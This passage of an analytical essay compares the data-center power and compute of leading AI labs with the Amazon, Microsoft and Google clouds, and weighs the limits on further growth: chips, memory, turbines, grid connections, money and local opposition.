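The labs probably used a similar share of the three clouds' own chips. Google DeepMind had slightly under 2 million H100-equivalents in operation, OpenAI had 1.7 million and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their computing power, as Epoch AI notes, and OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. If the three clouds had supplied all 4.9 million, the labs' share would be 56% of the 8.8 million the clouds had running. The true share is closer to half because Oracle and CoreWeave supplied some of OpenAI's computing power.

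Many other customers use the rest. Smaller developers train and run their own language models, and companies serve models that anyone can download. Others use AI chips for images, audio, biology and robotics. Google and Meta also depend on large AI models to choose the ads and videos they show. Meta attributes part of a 30% increase in the time people spend watching Instagram videos to better recommendations.

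## What the comparison implies for scaling AI compute

At the end of 2025, the largest AI site had about 2% as much power as all the data centers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI's computing had 6–7% as much. Most of the three companies' capacity is used for other work, which limits how much AI can grow inside the existing cloud. A lab that kept tripling its power every year would outgrow all of that capacity before 2030.

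### AI and the three clouds side by side

Labs' power figures are mostly for IT power. By that measure, the three clouds had 29 GW at the end of 2025, about 10 GW of which ran AI chips.

| | IT power, end of 2025 | Relative to the clouds' 29 GW | Relative to their 10 GW for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | about 0.2 GW | 0.7% | 2% |
| Largest AI site | 0.6 GW | 2% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | 6.6% | 19% |
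| Five leading labs together | 6.7 GW | 23% | 67% |

These percentages compare sizes and don't measure how much of the clouds' capacity the labs used, because Meta and SpaceXAI have their own data centers and OpenAI also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. The uncertainty in the clouds' total makes little difference, since OpenAI's figure is between 5% and 9% across the plausible range of 26 to 46 GW of facility power.

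In 2026 the capacity of the largest site grew only slightly faster than the combined capacity of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The three companies should have 41 GW of IT power by the end of the year, and New Carlisle's 1,037 MW is about 2.5% of that. If OpenAI reaches the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expect, its capacity will be equal to 12–15% of the three companies' total, about double the previous percentage.

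Converting the clouds' ordinary data halls, which have about 19 GW of IT power, would not sustain AI's growth for long. If the companies moved every website and database elsewhere and gave all 19 GW to OpenAI, and OpenAI kept tripling its power each year, it would fill the halls in about 2.2 years, by early 2028. Most of the halls are also hard to convert, so AI's growth depends mainly on new construction.

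### When one lab would draw level with the clouds

OpenAI's power tripled in both 2024 and 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each plan to double their capacity in about two years. If both rates continued, with the clouds' total rounded to 30 GW of IT power, OpenAI would draw level after *t* years:

1.9 × 3^*t* = 30 × 2^(*t*/2)

*t* = ln(30 ÷ 1.9) ÷ (ln 3 − ½ ln 2) = 2.76 ÷ 0.75 = 3.7 years

That is around August 2029, when each side would have about 107 GW. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate OpenAI would need to reach 12 GW by the end of 2027, both sides would have about 160 GW after 4.8 years.

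| End of | Lab tripling yearly | Lab growing 2.5-fold yearly | Three clouds doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.9 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 5.7 GW | 4.8 GW | 42 GW |
| 2027 | 17 GW | 12 GW | 60 GW |
| 2028 | 51 GW | 30 GW | 85 GW |
| 2029 | 154 GW | 74 GW | 120 GW |
| 2030 | 462 GW | 186 GW | 170 GW |

The time the lab would need to catch up depends much more on the growth rates than on the size of the clouds today. Across the plausible range for the clouds' current IT power, 22 to 38 GW, it varies only from 3.3 to 4.0 years. If the lab doubled its power each year instead of tripling it, catching up would take eight years.

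This comparison is not a forecast, because labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent from these same clouds, so much of the labs' growth is also the clouds' growth. In the table, the tripling lab adds 34 GW in 2028, while the three clouds together add only 25 GW. Even if the clouds rented the lab everything they built that year, it would still need 9 GW from elsewhere.

The growth rates will also change. OpenAI's goal of 30 GW by 2030 implies growth of about 36% a year after 2027, slightly less than the clouds' 41% in the table. At those rates, OpenAI would reach at most about a fifth of the clouds' capacity.

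The cost makes the faster projection even less believable. At $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 107 GW would cost a single lab about $4 trillion. Including cooling, the lab would need about a fifth of US power generation, based on Epoch AI's estimate that 30 GW is about 5% of it.

### Whether twenty years of building can be repeated in three

One argument for expecting AI's growth to slow starts from the clouds' history:

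1. Three of the richest and most experienced builders of data centers took 20 years to reach 35 GW.
2. AI developers plan to add a similar amount in about three years.
3. Builders can't go many times faster than they have gone so far.
4. Most of the planned capacity will therefore come late or never open.

The first premise is true, but the pace of building has increased. Thirty-five gigawatts in 20 years is an average of 1.75 GW a year, while the three companies added about 9.5 GW in 2025. By then, more than half of their capacity was under three years old. They could build another 35 GW in 3.7 years at the 2025 pace, or in 2.5 years at the 14 GW projected for 2026. Repeating two decades of building in three years therefore no longer requires much acceleration, and Meta, Oracle and the neoclouds are building too.

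A better version of the argument is that the next gigawatts will be harder to build than the earlier ones. Dwarkesh writes that for two decades, data-center companies reused power equipment left behind by American steel mills, car factories and other industry. Google put its first data center across from a former aluminum plant. Companies now have to build from scratch at a much larger scale, while competing with each other for equipment and skilled workers.

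This weakens the case that construction will keep speeding up. It doesn't show that construction will return to its old average, and the cloud companies' additions rose every year from 2023 to 2025 despite the competition for sites.

New Carlisle seems to have passed 1 GW of facility power by about March 2026. In 2025, a reader commenting on Dwarkesh's essay had objected that no 1 GW data center was operating and that nobody in the United States could simply connect one to the grid. The first objection is now out of date, but connecting to the grid is still a serious problem, which is why some of the largest sites have their own gas turbines.

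### Whether recent growth can simply continue

The opposite argument is that OpenAI and its rivals should be able to keep quadrupling their computing power each year through 2030. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, and the money, better chips and new sites that made that possible are still available.

The weak premise is that the same sources of growth will remain available. A lab's computing power can grow because the world has more AI chips or because the lab uses a larger share of them, but that share can't exceed 100%. Epoch AI calls the room for a lab's share to grow *headroom*. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they had plenty of headroom.

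In Epoch AI's illustration, the two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. Other labs are growing too, so the remaining share could run out sooner.

Epoch AI's more recent data suggest that AI compute is growing more slowly worldwide than in this May 2026 illustration. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

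These growth rates are for new chips, and total computing power grows at a slightly different rate. If the world's computing power tripled in 2025, two-thirds of the year-end total was added that year. Adding 2.5 times as much in 2026 would multiply the total by 2.7. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports almost the same rate, 2.6-fold, for the year to mid-2026. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* had found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

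The next table repeats the headroom calculation with the newer rate.

| End of | Two labs' share if the world total triples yearly | Share if it grows 2.6-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 20% |
| 2026 | 27% | 31% |
| 2027 | 36% | 47% |
| 2028 | 47% | 73% |
| 2029 | 63% | over 100%, which is impossible |
| 2030 | 84% | – |

At the newer rate, the two labs would have to slow down by 2029. They may slow down earlier, because cloud companies have committed much of the headroom to other customers in long contracts. A lab that wants it may have to buy someone out, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1.

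Some of the apparent slowdown in world growth could be temporary. Bogaart and colleagues caution that the evidence of a further slowdown since 2024 isn't statistically significant, and that any such slowdown may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its Rubin chips, and Epoch AI points out that it had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

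Once the headroom is gone, a lab can quadruple its computing power only if the world's total also quadruples. Epoch AI estimates that world spending on AI chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips, but its own inputs imply a steeper increase. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so buying four times as much computing power as the year before would take about 3.1 times as much money (4 ÷ 1.3). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, more than a quarter of US GDP.

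Recent chips have improved faster than that. The big cloud companies' capital spending has grown about 70% a year, and if AI spending has grown at the same rate, computing power per dollar has risen about 47% a year. Even at that rate, the labs would need to spend 2.7 times as much each year as the year before. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

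The headroom argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on which shortage comes first. It also doesn't imply that AI progress will stop. If spending stayed flat, companies would still add new and better chips every year, and labs could train new models with the computing power they already had.

### More computing from each gigawatt

A lab can increase its computing power faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt:

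growth in computing power = growth in power × growth in computing per watt

Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI show the effect.

| End of | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 890 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years and its computing power 17-fold, so computing per watt rose by about 34% a year. Epoch AI calculated the chip numbers from the power figures, using an assumed mix of chips, so the table isn't independent evidence of the improvement. But according to Epoch AI, the single-site record for power doubles every 10 months and the one for computing power every seven, which implies a similar gain of about 43% a year in computing per watt.

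If OpenAI could increase its power only as fast as the cloud companies, doubling it every two years, it would have 5.4 GW by the end of 2028 instead of the 51 GW in the earlier projection. With the chips it had in 2025, that would supply 4.8 million H100-equivalents. If computing per watt rose by 34% a year, it would supply 11.6 million, which is 6.8 times OpenAI's 2025 computing capacity from 2.8 times as much power.

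That is probably a little too optimistic, because the average efficiency of a lab's chips depends on how fast it adds new ones. When a lab triples its power in a year, two-thirds of its power runs new hardware. A lab with no new power has to replace old chips to increase its computing power. If it replaces a fifth of them with chips that are twice as efficient, its computing power rises by only 20%.

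H100-equivalents also understate the recent gains for inference. To generate each *token* (a word or piece of a word), a model has to fetch large amounts of data from memory, so a chip's memory and its links to other chips can matter as much as its arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes all three. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

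Nvidia reports an even larger jump for its newest system, Vera Rubin, which handled up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when running coding agents (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Nvidia measured this itself in a favorable case, and the machines are too new to have much effect on the world total. An independent benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis would be a better guide. It replays real coding tasks and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed (Artificial Analysis, *All articles*).

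More efficient chips don't necessarily reduce demand for power, because people also use more AI. Koparkar cites data showing that an agent uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, companies will use efficient chips to serve more requests and will still want as much power as they can get.

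A gigawatt total is therefore a poor measure of how much useful work AI can do. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the AI hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. For the same power, the choice of model changes the number of agents at least tenfold.

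### Chips and memory

AI data centers need chips as well as power, and in 2025 manufacturers couldn't make enough chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies two bottlenecks: high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory placed beside an AI processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. The main processors, called logic dies, weren't in short supply. Li and Bye still treated memory as the limit in October 2026, when they based their forecast of chip production on projected memory shipments through 2027.

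China shows how much chips can matter when power is plentiful. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but Huawei's large AI data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Money could relieve part of the chip shortage. Dwarkesh calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could have paid for the last three years of capital spending at TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. If chip factories cost that little compared with what customers spend on AI hardware, those customers could afford to subsidize new ones. But this calculation covers processor factories, and the recent bottlenecks were in memory and packaging. New factories also take time to build, so extra money would add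 little supply in 2027.

Production can still jump when a bottleneck eases. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. If these chips need as much power per unit of computing as Google's AI buildings in The Dalles, the third quarter's shipments need about 1.5 GW of IT power, or 1.8 GW with cooling. Four such quarters would need over 7 GW, twice what Google is on course to add in 2026. Newer TPUs may need less power, and some will go into other companies' buildings. But if shipments stay this high, Google could run short of powered buildings before chips.

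### Turbines, transformers and the grid

The United States can generate enough electricity for the AI data centers planned over the next year or two. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected that AI data centers in the country would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Most other countries could host at most a few gigawatts of AI data centers without expanding their power supply.

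Getting that electricity to a particular site on time is harder. Connecting a large new power source to the US grid takes over five years, according to Dwarkesh, while a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. Companies that don't want to wait can install gas turbines next to the data center. The plan for Stargate Abilene was to start with on-site turbines and connect to the grid later.

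Gas turbines are also scarce. In 2025, the three largest manufacturers expected to sell about 100 GW of them over five years to all their customers. That is less than the roughly 130 GW of facility power that one lab would need to catch up with the cloud companies in 2029. The manufacturers are reluctant to expand because they expanded before a predicted boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when demand collapsed. Companies that make transformers and switchgear face the same risk, since a new factory takes decades to pay for itself.

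Dwarkesh argues that AI companies could get data centers running sooner by paying more for power, and the arithmetic supports this. Power generation is about 7% of a data center's cost, or $2.7 billion of the $38 billion per gigawatt, so paying double would add $2.7 billion. The computing equipment costs about $25 billion and lasts around five years, so leaving it idle costs $5 billion a year. A company with chips waiting in a warehouse should therefore be willing to pay double for power if that gets the site running about six months sooner.

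The existing grid also has spare capacity outside its busiest hours. Dwarkesh cites a Duke University study which found that the US grid could serve another 76 GW if data centers cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That is more than twice the three clouds' total at the end of 2025. Using all of it would require data center operators to agree to the cuts and be able to build near the spare capacity. Even then, it would run out by about 2028 in the most optimistic scenarios for AI.

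Construction workers could become the tightest constraint. The 1.2 GW Abilene project employed over 5,000 people. At that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take about 417,000 people, compared with 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in the US. But fewer would be needed if crews moved from one site to the next. If companies built 100 GW over five years and each site took two years, about 40 GW would be under construction at a time, requiring about 167,000 people. That is still a lot of specialists to find, and companies can use high pay to attract workers from other projects faster than they can train new electricians.

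### Money

The largest buyers can no longer pay for much faster growth out of their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. To keep increasing their spending after that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Investment in data centers, computing hardware and networks had already risen from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP.

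Lenders and investors have so far been willing to finance the expansion. Epoch AI studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The main reason is the labs' revenue. Dwarkesh estimated that capital spending on behalf of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 was about five times their combined revenue, which was on track to reach $20 billion. By May 2026, Anthropic alone reportedly had annualized revenue of about $45 billion.

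Spending has risen along with revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Neither rate can continue for long unless customers keep paying much more each year, so money could quickly become the main limit if revenue growth slowed.

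Money affects all of the physical limits. Well-funded companies can pay memory makers to expand, outbid other turbine buyers and raise electricians' wages. If investors lost confidence, demand for memory, turbines and electricians would fall together, and the shortages would disappear without AI compute growing any faster.

### Local opposition

Extra money helps less when residents don't want a data center nearby. OpenAI began to reconsider its 2027 plans after the November 2026 elections, but it isn't yet clear how much capacity local opposition will delay.

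Companies can avoid some of the resistance by building elsewhere, since most AI work doesn't have to be done close to users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. If a county rejects a project, the company may simply build it in another county. Statewide restrictions would matter more, particularly in places such as Texas, where natural gas is abundant and permits are easier to get.

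On-site power is the fastest way to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but it can make local opposition worse because it brings noise and exhaust to the neighborhood. Federal air-pollution rules already limit companies to running large diesel generators for short periods, and Epoch AI notes that xAI may have installed gas turbines in Memphis before it had permits. Companies that want on-site power therefore depend on permission from the people it affects most.

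### What Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the skeptics expect

SemiAnalysis is the most optimistic about construction, forecasting more than 50 GW of new data centers worldwide in 2027. Epoch AI expects fast growth in the near term but doubts that it can last, because of the spending it would require once the labs run out of headroom. These views are compatible, since SemiAnalysis's forecast is mainly about 2027 and Epoch AI's doubts are mainly about the end of the decade.

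Brad Gerstner guessed about half of SemiAnalysis's figure for 2027, and Ed Zitron doubts even the capacity Microsoft has already reported, though the electricity data contradict Zitron's lowest estimates. Delays are a stronger reason for doubt, and will probably keep the 2027 total well below 50 GW. If many campuses open a few months late, as some of those Epoch AI tracks have, a large part of the capacity expected in 2027 will move into 2028.

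Nobody in this debate has shown that companies can build a gigawatt a week, Sam Altman's most ambitious goal. Dwarkesh modeled a scenario in which AI raises economic growth to 30% a year by 2035. Even then, the leading company doesn't reach a gigawatt a week until 2036, and AI worldwide uses twice as much power as the United States generates today. In a second scenario, investment crashes around 2029. Both scenarios rest on invented inputs, so they show what each outcome would require, not how likely it is.

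Companies will have to plan their 2030 capacity by 2028, well before they know which of these futures will occur. Dwarkesh calculates that if they plan for spending to grow 30% a year but later want 40%, they will be about 20 GW short in 2030.
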